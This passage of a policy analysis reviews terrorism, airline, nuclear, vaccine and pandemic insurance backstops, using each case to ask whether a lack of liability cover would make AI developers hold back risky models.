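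A business that wants terrorism cover buys it from an ordinary insurer, which passes most of the risk and the premium to Pool Re. After an attack, the insurer pays a fixed amount and Pool Re pays the rest out of its fund. If the fund runs out, the British Treasury lends Pool Re enough to pay valid claims, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums.

Pool Re pays for this guarantee every year, whether or not an attack happens. Since 2015 the charge has been half of its premium income. Pool Re has paid claims for several large bombs, including those in London's Bishopsgate in 1993 and in Manchester in 1996, but has never needed the Treasury's money. British taxpayers have made a profit so far, though they could still face a very large bill.

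The American scheme mostly collects money after an attack, from every commercial policyholder. Pool Re collects premiums beforehand from those who buy the cover, and has charged more in central London than in the countryside. It also gives discounts for approved security measures. The British scheme therefore gives customers some financial reason to reduce the risk, while an American business pays the federal surcharge however secure its building is. Since 2003 Pool Re has also covered damage from chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

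### What businesses did without cover

The main claim about the American gap is that it stopped about $15 billion of building projects. President Bush repeated the figure in autumn 2002 while urging Congress to pass the Act. The figure came from a September 2002 survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group for large property owners. The group reported that owners had delayed or cancelled $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states because they couldn't get terrorism insurance.

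The Roundtable was campaigning for the Act, and the owners who reported stalled projects stood to benefit from it. Its total also combined cancelled projects with delayed ones, which owners might have resumed a few months later. The American economy had been in recession in 2001 and many offices were empty, so some of the projects might have stalled anyway. Spending on commercial buildings fell again in 2003, after the Act had restored cover, which suggests that the lack of insurance wasn't the main reason for the slump.

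Even at face value, $15.5 billion was less than a tenth of what private companies spent each year on non-residential construction.

GAO was more cautious. In early 2002 it reported that property owners and lenders were having trouble finding enough cover at any price, and it warned that this could slow the economy. It said the full effects were still unclear because insurers were withdrawing cover as each policy came up for renewal. In May 2004 it described earlier concerns that the lack of insurance had delayed or cancelled some projects, and fears that others would follow, but it did not endorse a national total.

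The gap in cover could stop a project mainly because many loan agreements required full property insurance. A bank that lends $200 million against an office tower doesn't want to lose its collateral in an attack. The lender to the Mall of America in Minnesota insisted on separate terrorism cover, and the mall's owners went to court over it. In September 2002 the credit rating agency Moody's downgraded about $4.5 billion of bonds backed by mortgages on large buildings because the buildings lacked terrorism cover. The lenders' insurance requirements are an example of the permission route, though lenders could waive them and some did.

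Most buildings stayed open. Their owners bore the risk themselves or bought a small amount of cover at a high price. The 2002 World Cup in Japan and South Korea also went ahead. Its insurer had cancelled the policy after the attacks, but another company replaced the cover.

The behaviour of these owners is only indirect evidence of how AI developers would behave. An office owner is a possible victim of terrorism and does little to make an attack more likely. Losing cover might stop the owner from building a tower, but it can't deter the terrorist. A developer without liability cover differs from the owner because its own decisions affect the chance of harm.

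### What investors thought of the Act

The economists Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins, Christopher Lewis and Ran Wei used share prices to look for the effect of the Act. If the lack of cover was seriously hurting builders and property companies, their shares should have risen on news that made federal help more likely.

Bills moved slowly through Congress. The House passed one in November 2001 that would have offered insurers short-term federal loans, but the Senate had not acted by late February 2002, according to the American Land Title Association's *Reps. Oxley and Kelly Release Excerpts from GAO Report* (2002). In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (2004), Brown and colleagues identified 13 events leading up to the Act. For each event, they compared share returns in the affected industries (banking, construction, insurance, property investment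 trusts, transport and public utilities) with the returns expected from movements in the whole market.

The effects were mostly negative. For property and casualty insurers, the Act was at best neutral, perhaps because they could no longer refuse to cover terrorism. Brown and colleagues suggested that the other industries may have lost value because the Act hindered better private solutions, or because it did little about nuclear, chemical and biological attacks.

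They also suggested that investors had expected the government to rescue businesses after another attack, so a formal scheme with deductibles and surcharges could look worse than an informal rescue. Trout calls this effect charity hazard, meaning that the prospect of a bailout limits what a firm expects to lose. Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, which makes the property industry's case for renewal, similarly warns that the federal government would face strong pressure to put together aid in a hurry after an attack on underinsured businesses.

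The results don't prove that the Act did harm, because investors may have anticipated some of the events, and other news can move a whole industry's shares on any given day. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that a lack of insurance was holding back a large part of the construction industry, since investors in builders would then have had good reason to welcome the Act.

### Who buys the cover, and what it does for safety

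Once insurers had to offer terrorism cover, most customers turned it down at first. In 2003, the first full year of the Act, 27% of policies included it, according to the U.S. Treasury. GAO thought businesses might have seen their own risk as low. The share of policies with terrorism cover rose to about 60% by 2006.

In 2025, 76% of policies included terrorism cover, but those policies accounted for only 41% of the total limits on insured property, down from 51% a year earlier. These figures exclude captives and workers' compensation. The low share of property limits suggests that many valuable buildings lack the cover, even though it is cheap. When insurers charge for it, the price averages 2% to 3% of the premium, and policies that bring in about 31% of premiums include it free.

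Some projects exist partly because of the Act, since their lenders demanded terrorism cover. But only 27% of policies included it in 2003, and the share would have been far higher if nearly all lenders had demanded it. This casts doubt on a claim that Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an insurers' trade group, made to Insurance Journal (2026). He said that virtually every office building, stadium and transport hub of the past two decades exists partly because of the Act.

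There is much less evidence on whether insured buildings took more precautions. No good comparison of precautions in insured and uninsured buildings seems to exist. The Act lists six matters that Treasury must report on, and building security isn't one of them.

Terrorism cover costs so little that discounts are unlikely to have a large effect on security. A company that pays $200,000 a year for property insurance might pay about $5,000 of that for terrorism cover. A 10% discount for better security would save it $500, far less than the cost of one guard. An insurer that includes the cover free has no separate charge to discount. Extra security may also do less for society than for the owner, because it can send an attacker to another building.

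### The airlines' seven days

Airlines are a clearer test of what happens when insurers withdraw, because they needed liability insurance to operate and suddenly lost much of it.

Before the attacks, a large airline might have had $1 billion or more of cover for deaths and damage on the ground, including harm from war and hijacking. Insurers could cancel the war and hijacking cover at seven days' notice, and they gave that notice on September 17, 2001. They then offered to restore up to $50 million of the war and hijacking cover for a surcharge of $1.25 per passenger.

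That was far less than the banks and leasing companies that owned aircraft required, and far less than the law required in some countries. Airlines warned that they would have to ground their fleets.

They never had to carry out the threat. Congress passed an emergency law on September 21, and President Bush signed it the next day. It let the government insure American airlines against war and terrorism at home as well as abroad. If terrorists attacked an airline's plane in the next 180 days, the government could also take over the airline's liability above $100 million to people on the ground. Britain and other European countries announced their own guarantees in the same few days.

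The new schemes put most of the risk on taxpayers. Suppose a European airline had previously held $1 billion of cover, and one of its planes was hijacked and caused $1 billion of damage in a city. The airline's private insurers would have paid the first $50 million, and its government could have owed the other $950 million. Governments charged airlines little or nothing at first, although private insurers demanded a high price for much less cover.

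The American law also applied retroactively to the attacks, limiting the liability of the airlines whose planes were hijacked to the insurance they held. Families who gave up the right to sue could instead claim from a federal fund, which paid them about $7 billion. If a firm expects that kind of help after a disaster, the price route gives it much less reason to take care, even when it is rich enough to pay for the damage.

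Airline security improved mainly because governments ordered it. American regulators made airlines fit stronger cockpit doors, and a federal agency took over passenger screening.

Some emergency schemes lasted much longer than others. Private insurers began offering larger amounts of war liability cover again within months, at higher prices than before the attacks. European governments extended their guarantees several times and ended them by October 31, 2002, about 13 months after they began. European airlines bought private cover and kept flying.

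In the United States, by contrast, Congress expanded the federal scheme in November 2002 to include the aircraft, their crews and their passengers. It also capped an airline's premium for the whole package at twice what it had been paying the government for liability cover alone. American airlines had little reason to go back to private insurers at that price, and Congress kept renewing the scheme until December 2014. When it expired, they bought private cover, 12 years after their European competitors did.

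## Nuclear power and vaccines: firms that would not proceed uninsured

Most American building owners carried on without terrorism cover in 2002, but the companies planning the first private nuclear reactors in the 1950s said they would not run them without more liability cover. In 1976, four vaccine makers held back a vaccine they had already produced because they lacked insurance. No law required the reactor companies or the vaccine makers to insure. They feared an accident would cost them more than the work was worth, so they are the best examples of the price route.

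### What insurers offered the nuclear industry

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned that year that an accident could cause more damage than any contractor or insurance company could pay for.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, let a group of insurance executives study its records in 1955. They reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything else in industry. No insurer could safely take on the risk alone, so insurers formed three pools to share it. By May 1956 the pools expected to offer about $60 million of cover for each site. American insurers had never offered any other industry more than $15 million.

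Insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for nuclear power, four times their previous record, and refused to go higher. People often say, wrongly, that they refused to cover it at any price. But the worst accidents could cost far more than the insurers offered. In June 1956 the Commission estimated that a plant producing 200 megawatts of electricity could cause up to $900 million of property damage if all its radioactive material escaped. A study for the Commission in March 1957 raised the worst case to $7 billion of property damage and 3,400 deaths. The pools' cover would have paid for less than 1% of that damage.

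### What the companies threatened to do

Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, told Congress in 1955 that it was large enough to start building a reactor without insurance. It expected insurers to find a solution in the three or four years before the plant was ready. By March 1956 it was still willing to build the reactor, but would not load the fuel until it was covered for a catastrophe. Other utilities said they would not even start building. Time reported in 1956 that McCune called liability "the gravest problem now facing the atomic energy business" and that no private nuclear power plant was under construction.

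Companies that wanted federal protection had a reason to exaggerate their reluctance to proceed without it. In January 1956, a panel advising Congress thought that for at least the next two or three years, a lack of insurance would not delay much private work. When a bill to protect the industry did not come to a vote that summer, industry representatives assured Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that this would not hold up their projects. In August, the Commission gave a group of companies permission to build a reactor near Detroit.

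Strauss later explained that companies were still investing because they expected the bill to pass in the next session. The lack of insurance therefore didn't stop early work, and nobody found out whether the owners would have left finished reactors idle.

The threat not to proceed uninsured was most believable when it came from manufacturers. General Electric sold about $4 billion of products a year, very few of them nuclear, and one reactor accident could have bankrupted the company. Some later evidence comes from India, which passed a law in 2010 that let the operator of a damaged reactor recover money from its suppliers. General Electric and Westinghouse built no new reactors there in the following 15 years, while Russia's state-owned nuclear company kept building. Disputes over price also held up the American projects, so liability may not have been decisive.

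### What the Price-Anderson Act gave them

The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957. Under its original terms, the owner of a large reactor bought $60 million of private cover, the government promised to pay the next $500 million, and the law capped everyone's combined liability at $560 million (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*, a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission). The cap protected the reactor's suppliers as well as its owner.

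The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to promise unlimited cover, because it thought any figure would be arbitrary. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (Johnson, 1990) reports that a congressional aide, James Ramey, proposed $500 million as a "cut it down the middle" compromise between unlimited cover and none. In return, owners paid $30 a year for each megawatt of heat their reactors could produce, so the owner of a 600-megawatt reactor paid $18,000 a year for $500 million of cover.

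Congressman Chet Holifield objected that the Act would let companies take undue risks with public safety. He argued that if hard-headed insurers would not fully insure a reactor, Congress should take that as a warning. He wanted the government to build reactors itself, on isolated sites. A bill for government reactors passed the Senate in July 1956 and narrowly failed in the House. If private companies had held back because they lacked insurance, the government might well have built more reactors. Holifield later changed sides, apparently persuaded that the industry had behaved responsibly.

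The Act also didn't lead to many orders right away. According to EBSCO, private utilities still thought reactors cost too much to build. Orders grew quickly only in the mid-1960s, after manufacturers began offering complete plants at a fixed price. Liability was an obstacle in the 1950s, but removing it was not enough to make nuclear power attractive.

### Who would pay for a nuclear accident today

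Beginning in 1975, Congress shifted responsibility for most of the promised money from taxpayers to reactor owners. By 1982 the industry's own cover exceeded $560 million, which ended the federal promise for large reactors. The table shows the current arrangement, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
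| Private policy | A pool of insurers | $500 million per site |
| Charges after an accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $8 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first three layers total about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability for an accident at one reactor. If an accident cost the public $10 billion, the private policy would pay $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million for each of their reactors. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion for an accident at a rival's plant. The law limits these charges to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the owners would need just over four years to pay.

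In 2024 Congress extended the system to newly licensed reactors until the end of 2065. A severe accident could still cost more than the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of costs outside the plant for the worst accidents the owners had modelled, and these ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion. The researchers put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster at over $200 billion. American victims would have to rely on Congress for any damage above the cap, and home insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

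### What the nuclear insurers did for safety

Insurers pressed for strict regulation from the start. The executives who studied the Commission's records said that reactors would be insurable only if the Commission kept its expert safety committee and enforced strict standards. The liability pool also employs engineers to inspect plants, and it charges more for plants that perform badly.

The surcharges can't have given owners much reason to improve. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, liability cover for a site with one reactor cost about $1.1 million on average in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns almost that much in a day, so a 20% surcharge would cost its owner less than six hours of sales. The inspections may have been more useful, since an outside engineer can find a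 fault that the owner has missed.

Owners have much more to lose from damage to the plant than from liability claims. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the cleanup cost $973 million, but the owners had only $300 million of property insurance. Regulators later required at least $1.06 billion of such cover at each site, so that a bankrupt owner would not abandon a contaminated reactor.

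The accident also led utilities to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades its members' plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, considers those grades when setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades, but federal regulators were also tightening their rules, so it is uncertain how much the mutual contributed. However, the charges after an accident give every owner a direct reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, which an ordinary insurance policy would not do.

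### How large the subsidy is

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because it spares reactor owners the full cost of their worst accidents. Estimates of the subsidy's value vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and reduced the later figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

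The estimates are so far apart because they depend on the assumed accident rate, as a rough calculation shows. A $57 billion accident would exceed the $16.3 billion cap by about $40.5 billion. If each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of such an accident every year, the average uncovered cost is $405,000 per reactor per year. At 1 in 10,000, it is about $4 million. Neither figure is absurd, since private insurers and the government once disagreed by a factor of 50 about the rate of serious accidents.

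The price of private cover would also include the insurers' cost of capital. At the 8% assumed earlier, that comes to $3.2 billion a year on $40.5 billion, or $34 million for each of the 95 reactors. The subsidy is therefore small if measured by the average cost to taxpayers or victims, but large if measured by what owners would pay for private cover. The larger figure is the one that matters for whether companies would have built reactors without the Act. Arceneaux and colleagues report that utilities and suppliers have said they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability, although these firms have an interest in keeping the limit.

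### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

The vaccine makers did more than make threats. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and government scientists feared a pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Four companies, including Merck and Merrell, were to make about 200 million doses.

The manufacturers were already nervous about lawsuits. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against Wyeth, another of the four, to the family of a baby who caught polio after taking its vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a government-commissioned history of the programme, explains that Wyeth had packed a printed warning with its shipments and experts had testified that the vaccine was not to blame. The court still held that Wyeth had failed to warn the family adequately. The Cato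 Institute argued in 1985 that the ruling threatened to make vaccine producers pay for any condition a jury blamed on a vaccine, whatever warning they had given.

The government planned to spend about $100 million on vaccine, or 50 cents a dose. At that price, one damages award of $200,000 would have equaled a company's revenue from 400,000 doses.

Merck's main insurer warned on April 8 that cover for the swine flu vaccine was not feasible "at virtually any price". On June 25 an insurance trade association told health officials that no manufacturer would have cover after June 30. One official laughed and another was incredulous, because insurers had never abandoned a vaccination programme before.

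The insurers worried less about huge awards than about the cost of defending the companies in court, which their policies obliged them to do even when a claim was baseless. If one in 10,000 of 200 million doses had led to a lawsuit, and each case had cost $5,000 to defend, the insurers would have owed $100 million in legal fees even if they had won every case. They had no experience to help them estimate the number of lawsuits, and they feared that a president's involvement in an election year would make people angrier if something went wrong.

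The manufacturers refused to bear the risk, even temporarily. They kept making vaccine but stored it in bulk instead of bottling it, which ruled out vaccinating people in July or August. In mid-July Merrell announced that it would stop production. A group of insurers then tried to arrange a joint policy. Some companies agreed, for a high fee, to cover each manufacturer's first $12.5 million of losses, but nobody would cover more. The group gave up on July 30. Insurers had also been willing to cover only part of the loss from nuclear power, but this time even the partial offer fell through.

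Congress had shown little interest in taking over the liability until people who attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of a mysterious pneumonia. Tests soon ruled out swine flu, but the scare had made members of Congress afraid of being blamed for a real outbreak. The *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976*, which became law on August 12, required people injured by the vaccine to sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The government could then recover money from any manufacturer that had been negligent.

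Vaccinations began in October, but the pandemic never came. The government stopped the vaccinations in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill. Later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

About 4,000 people filed claims totaling more than $3 billion, and the government eventually paid roughly $90 million. Divided equally among the four manufacturers, that is over $22 million each, above the $12.5 million that insurers had been willing to cover. The insurers had good reason to be cautious, although they had not predicted this side effect. The comparison isn't exact, because the government decided in 1978 to compensate people with the syndrome without making them prove negligence. Private insurers would probably have fought more of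 those claims and spent more on lawyers.

The manufacturers could probably have survived losses of that size, since Merck alone sold more than $1 billion of products a year. They withheld the vaccine because they had little to gain and expected the government to give in. Their refusal delayed the programme but didn't make the vaccine safer or prevent the injuries, because they released the same vaccine once the government took over the liability.

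### Childhood vaccines and the 1986 scheme

A similar dispute arose in the 1980s over DTP, a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Some parents blamed it for brain damage, and lawsuits rose from a few a year around 1980 to more than 200 in 1986. Two of the three companies that sold it nationally stopped selling it in 1984, citing lawsuits and the cost of liability insurance, though one soon resumed. Doctors had to postpone some children's booster doses. The price of a dose rose from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, and about $8 of that was for liability.

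Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Since 1988, people who believe a covered vaccine has injured them must apply to a federal fund before they can sue the manufacturer. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and they qualify more easily if their injury is one the government already recognises as a side effect. A tax on vaccines pays for the fund. The tax is 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25. The fund has paid more than $5 billion.

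This scheme transfers the cost to everyone who buys vaccines, whereas taxpayers paid for the swine flu claims. It also makes lawsuits less of a threat to manufacturers. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act bars lawsuits claiming that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Two dissenting justices warned that this left manufacturers with too little reason to improve their products.

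Liability probably explains only part of the vaccine industry's decline. In the New York Academy of Sciences' *Are Lawyers the Problem with Flu Vaccines?*, the paediatrician Paul Offit counts 18 American companies making childhood vaccines in 1980 and four in the early 2000s. He blames lawsuits, but the number was still low more than a decade after the 1986 scheme removed most of the liability.

Neustadt and Fineberg report that before the swine flu programme, health officials had argued that companies were leaving because vaccines cost a lot to make and earned low profits, rather than because of liability. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) observed that few people had tried to measure the liability problem. Relias Media's *Flu shortage caused by liability fears?* reports that a trial lawyers' association later found only 46 reported lawsuits over flu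 vaccines since 1980, 39 of them over swine flu. That count leaves out cases that ended without a published decision, and trial lawyers have an interest in playing the problem down. The evidence that liability drove companies away is much stronger for DTP, where prices, lawsuits and exits all changed within a few years.

### Would AI developers hold back for the same reasons?

Insurers' refusals strongly affected the reactor and vaccine companies for four reasons. The companies had large assets in other businesses, they expected only modest profits from reactors or vaccines, the government wanted their product, and victims could easily tell whom to sue. Some of these reasons also apply to frontier developers.

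General Electric could stop building reactors, or Merck stop making flu vaccine, and remain a large, profitable company. Google is in a similar position, since it owns a huge advertising business that a lawsuit over AI could damage. But AI is nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business. If they stopped developing it for lack of insurance, their investors would lose most of what the insurance was meant to protect.

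The expected profits also differ greatly. A vaccine maker stood to earn a fraction of 50 cents a dose, while investors in AI developers hope for some of the largest profits in history. Trout describes the competition among developers as an existential race for market share, so a developer that paused for a year might never catch up, a risk Merrell did not face when it stopped making vaccine.

Governments want AI, and the United States wants to stay ahead of China. In 1976 Congress took over the vaccine makers' liability within seven weeks of learning that their insurance would end. A developer that refused to release an important model without liability protection might get a similar deal. But the government had to bargain with the vaccine makers because it wanted the vaccine more than they wanted to sell it. AI developers are already eager to sell, so the government has less reason to offer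 them anything.

Victims could trace a radiation leak to a reactor, and vaccine records showed who had made each dose. But after an AI-assisted cyberattack, the developer could blame the criminal, the business that deployed the model or the victim's poor security. It might also be unclear which company's model the attacker had used. Copyright claims are easier to trace to a developer, and developers have paid large sums over them without stopping work. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

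On this evidence, an insurer's refusal is most likely to stop a rich company from selling a risky sideline. Google, for example, might decide not to offer a specialised model for designing viruses if only a few laboratories would buy it and an outbreak could be traced to its use. It would be much less likely to give up its main general-purpose model, even if that model could help somebody design the same virus.

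## Pandemic exclusions and who paid for Covid closures

The reactor and vaccine companies knew they lacked cover and bargained over it before taking the risk. Most businesses that closed during Covid-19 also lacked cover, but many found out only when they tried to claim. American insurers had begun excluding viruses from property policies more than a decade earlier, but there is little sign that the exclusion made firms prepare for a pandemic.

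### The 2006 virus exclusion

Business interruption insurance, usually part of a property policy, replaces income that a business loses while it can't operate. According to the law firm Barclay Damon, it normally pays only if a covered event causes physical loss or damage to the business's property, the business suspends operations, and it loses income. A restaurant that shuts for three months after a kitchen fire meets all three conditions. If the government orders the same restaurant to shut for three months, it loses as much income, but its property is undamaged.

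Some policies also cover closures caused by disease. Many in Hong Kong did before SARS, a deadly coronavirus, reached the city in 2003. Insurers there paid record claims and then restricted or withdrew the cover, according to the South China Morning Post's *Insurers may not cover business losses related to Hong Kong’s shutdown orders*.

In the United States, ISO, which writes standard policy forms, announced a virus exclusion for commercial property policies in July 2006. *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006) gives the wording, which excludes any loss "caused by or resulting from any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" that can make people ill. The exclusion applies to contaminated property, lost income and closures ordered by the authorities. Insurance Journal reported that a second standard-forms organisation filed a similar clause that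 November because it feared a bird flu pandemic.

Podoshen, an analyst at ISO, wrote that property policies had not been paying for this kind of contamination. ISO worried that a pandemic would lead customers to claim for it anyway. It therefore presented the exclusion as a clarification rather than a cut in cover, so insurers had little reason to lower their prices and customers had little reason to notice the change. When NAIC surveyed insurers in 2020, 83% of business interruption policies excluded viruses or disease, and 98% required physical loss.

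### The policy that almost nobody bought

From 2018 a large company could buy pandemic cover separately. Insurance Journal's *New Marsh Coverage Protects Businesses From Pandemic Losses* (2018) describes PathogenRX, a policy launched by the broker Marsh, Munich Re and the epidemic modeller Metabiota. Most of these policies were to be parametric, meaning they would pay a fixed amount once an outbreak passed an agreed threshold, such as a number of deaths. A hotel chain would not have to prove damage to its buildings. Metabiota also scored diseases from 0 to 100 by how much they would frighten the public, since fear can keep guests away from a hotel before the virus arrives.

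Metabiota showed one large hospitality company that a severe outbreak could cost it $300 million to $800 million in a year. The company's chief risk officer wanted to buy pandemic insurance, but the company turned it down. Other potential customers said they would think about it the following year. The policy could cost millions of dollars, and finance directors didn't want to be the first in their industry to pay for it.

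Metabiota's founder, Nathan Wolfe, said in 2020 that as far as he knew, nobody had bought the policy. Gunther Kraut of Munich Re knew of one American health care company that had bought some pandemic protection. There was finally demand in January 2020, when the new virus was spreading in China, but Munich Re decided not to sell.

The Wimbledon tennis tournament was a rare exception because its organisers had insisted on a pandemic clause in their event cancellation policy after SARS. They had reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years, or $34 million in total, and were due to collect about $140 million when they cancelled the 2020 tournament. They could not get pandemic cover for 2021 but held the tournament anyway, with smaller crowds.

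Firms could also have prepared by saving. In 2016 JPMorgan Chase's research institute found that the median small American business had enough cash to last 27 days without income, and the median restaurant had enough for 16. These figures don't show whether firms saved more or less after the exclusion. But a restaurant owner who knew that no insurer would pay for a long closure would probably have wanted more than 16 days of cash, if the business could afford it.

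### Why American businesses lost in court

An Indiana theatre that expected to lose more than $1 million in revenue claimed on its business interruption policy in 2020. Its insurer refused to pay because the building had no physical damage, such as from a fire, and the theatre sued, Fortune (2020) reported. By July 2020, more than 184,000 American businesses had made claims related to Covid, and over 99% of the claims were unpaid, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Insuring against a Pandemic* (2020).

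Few of these businesses went to court. The University of Pennsylvania's tracker of Covid insurance lawsuits levelled off at just under 2,500, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers (mostly) successful on COVID-19 business interruption lawsuits*. That is a little over 1% of the number of claims, although some were class actions on behalf of many businesses.

At first, whether a lawsuit survived dismissal seemed to depend on whether the policy had a virus exclusion. In the Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker's November 2020 count of early dismissal rulings, insurers had won 16 and lost 3 when the policy had the exclusion, and won 4 and lost 8 when it didn't. A win for the policyholder at this stage meant only that the lawsuit could continue.

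The gap didn't last. JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation* gives the tracker's later totals, apparently from December 2021. By then, insurers had won over 95% of 570 such rulings in federal courts and over 76% of 176 in state courts. Most of these judges held that the virus had caused no direct physical loss or damage.

Almost all state supreme courts agreed. The National Law Review's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025) identifies North Carolina's as the only one to read "direct physical loss" differently. In 2024 that court sided with restaurants whose policies had no virus exclusion, because the government's orders had deprived them of the use of their property. On the same day it enforced a contamination exclusion against another business.

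Businesses whose policies had no virus exclusion therefore usually lost too. This suggests that silent cover for AI is less valuable than it seems. A fault in a shared AI model could stop 10,000 businesses from trading without damaging any of their buildings or equipment. Their property insurers could then refuse to pay for the same reason as in 2020, even if the policies never mentioned AI. Cyber policies are more likely to pay, because many cover income lost when computer systems fail.

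### Why British businesses did better

Many small British businesses had policies that covered closures without physical damage. A typical clause applied if somebody caught a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. Insurers argued that these clauses were meant for local outbreaks, and that a national lockdown would have closed the business even with no cases nearby.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British insurers treat customers, asked the courts to rule on a sample of policies. On January 15, 2021, the Supreme Court largely ruled against the insurers. It treated every Covid case in the country as an equal cause of the lockdown, so under many of these clauses a business only had to show that a case had occurred within the radius set by its policy.

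By March 2023 insurers had paid £1.41 billion in final settlements and £295 million in interim payments, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). The average final settlement was about £38,000. More than two years after the ruling, about 5,000 of the 43,027 businesses with accepted claims had still received nothing. These figures leave out the largest commercial contracts, so insurers paid more in total.

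Trout writes that many insurers thought they had excluded pandemics, but that courts ruled against them. This describes Britain much better than the United States, mainly because a typical American policy covered lost income only after physical damage.

### How much governments paid

Governments paid far more than insurers did. The main American scheme for small businesses was the Paycheck Protection Program, which made loans that a business didn't have to repay if it spent the money mostly on wages. The House committee reports that the programme's first $349 billion ran out within two weeks. By the time the programme closed in 2021, it had lent about $800 billion, nearly all of which the government later forgave.

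Leader's Edge (2025) reports that the broker WTW estimated American insurers would lose between $2.0 billion and $22.7 billion on business interruption and event cancellation. Even the highest figure is under 3% of what the Paycheck Protection Program lent. In Britain, where many businesses won in court, insurers had paid £1.7 billion by 2023, which was also under 3% of the roughly £70 billion the government spent on furloughed workers' wages.

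Public support did much of what pandemic insurance would have done, although nobody had paid a premium for it. The comparison is inexact because both governments supported firms that had never bought business interruption insurance, and some that had never closed.

The Paycheck Protection Program was also a wasteful kind of insurance. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23% to 34% of its money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. An insurer would have made each business prove its loss, but that takes time, and many restaurants could not have waited as long as some British policyholders did.

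Some British insurers deducted government support from their claim payments, so the public money reduced the insurers' costs as well as helping the businesses. The FCA told these insurers to reconsider the practice in light of its guidance.

### Why Congress did not create a pandemic backstop

Congresswoman Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act in May 2020. She modelled it on the terrorism backstop, but insurers could choose whether to take part. The government would have shared participating insurers' losses, up to $750 billion a year. The bill never reached a vote, and no later version has become law.

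One obstacle was the size of the loss. Insurers can recover the cost of a terrorist attack on one city over time from customers everywhere else, but a pandemic closes businesses in every city at once. An insurers' trade group estimated that paying every claim, regardless of exclusions, would cost $1 trillion a month. At that rate, Maloney's $750 billion would have lasted about three weeks.

The trade group had a reason to choose a high number. The rating agency AM Best calculated that two months of retroactive cover would reduce insurers' capital by up to half. Even half of today's $1.1 trillion surplus is $550 billion, far below the $2 trillion that the trade group's figure implies. But losing half their capital would still have left many insurers unable to pay for the next hurricane.

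Insurers also disagreed about how much of the risk they should bear. The main trade groups called pandemics uninsurable and proposed a federal scheme. Insurers would sell the cover for a fee, and a federal agency would pay businesses up to 80% of their revenue in an emergency. The House committee says Chubb proposed that insurers cover up to $60 billion of small firms' payroll costs and that the government take on up to $1.1 trillion for larger businesses.

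Republicans also raised doubts at a November 2020 hearing, transcribed in the House Financial Services Committee's *Insuring against a Pandemic* (2023). Steve Stivers suggested that automatic grants might work better than insurance. Patrick McHenry called parts of the bill unworkable and praised the Paycheck Protection Program. Maloney replied that the government would certainly step in during the next crisis, so it should plan ahead.

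Her argument may also explain why Congress felt little urgency. Many businesses had already received emergency aid and could expect more in another pandemic. Most businesses in 2020 could also reopen without pandemic cover because lenders did not require it, whereas in 2002 some lenders had refused to finance buildings without terrorism cover.

Independent film companies were an exception, because their financiers usually insisted on insurance. When insurers stopped covering Covid delays, many British productions could not start. In July 2020 the British government announced a £500 million scheme to compensate them, and filming resumed. The insurers' refusal had stopped productions through the permission route, until taxpayers took over the risk, as they had for the airlines in 2001.

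### What insurers offered instead

Insurers mostly responded to Covid by making their exclusions clearer. Marsh's *Building Pandemic Resilience Through Public Private Partnership* reports that they began explicitly excluding communicable diseases from property and liability policies. Verisk, ISO's parent company, drafted optional clauses that gave limited cover for closures ordered by the authorities, but each insurer decided whether to file and sell them.

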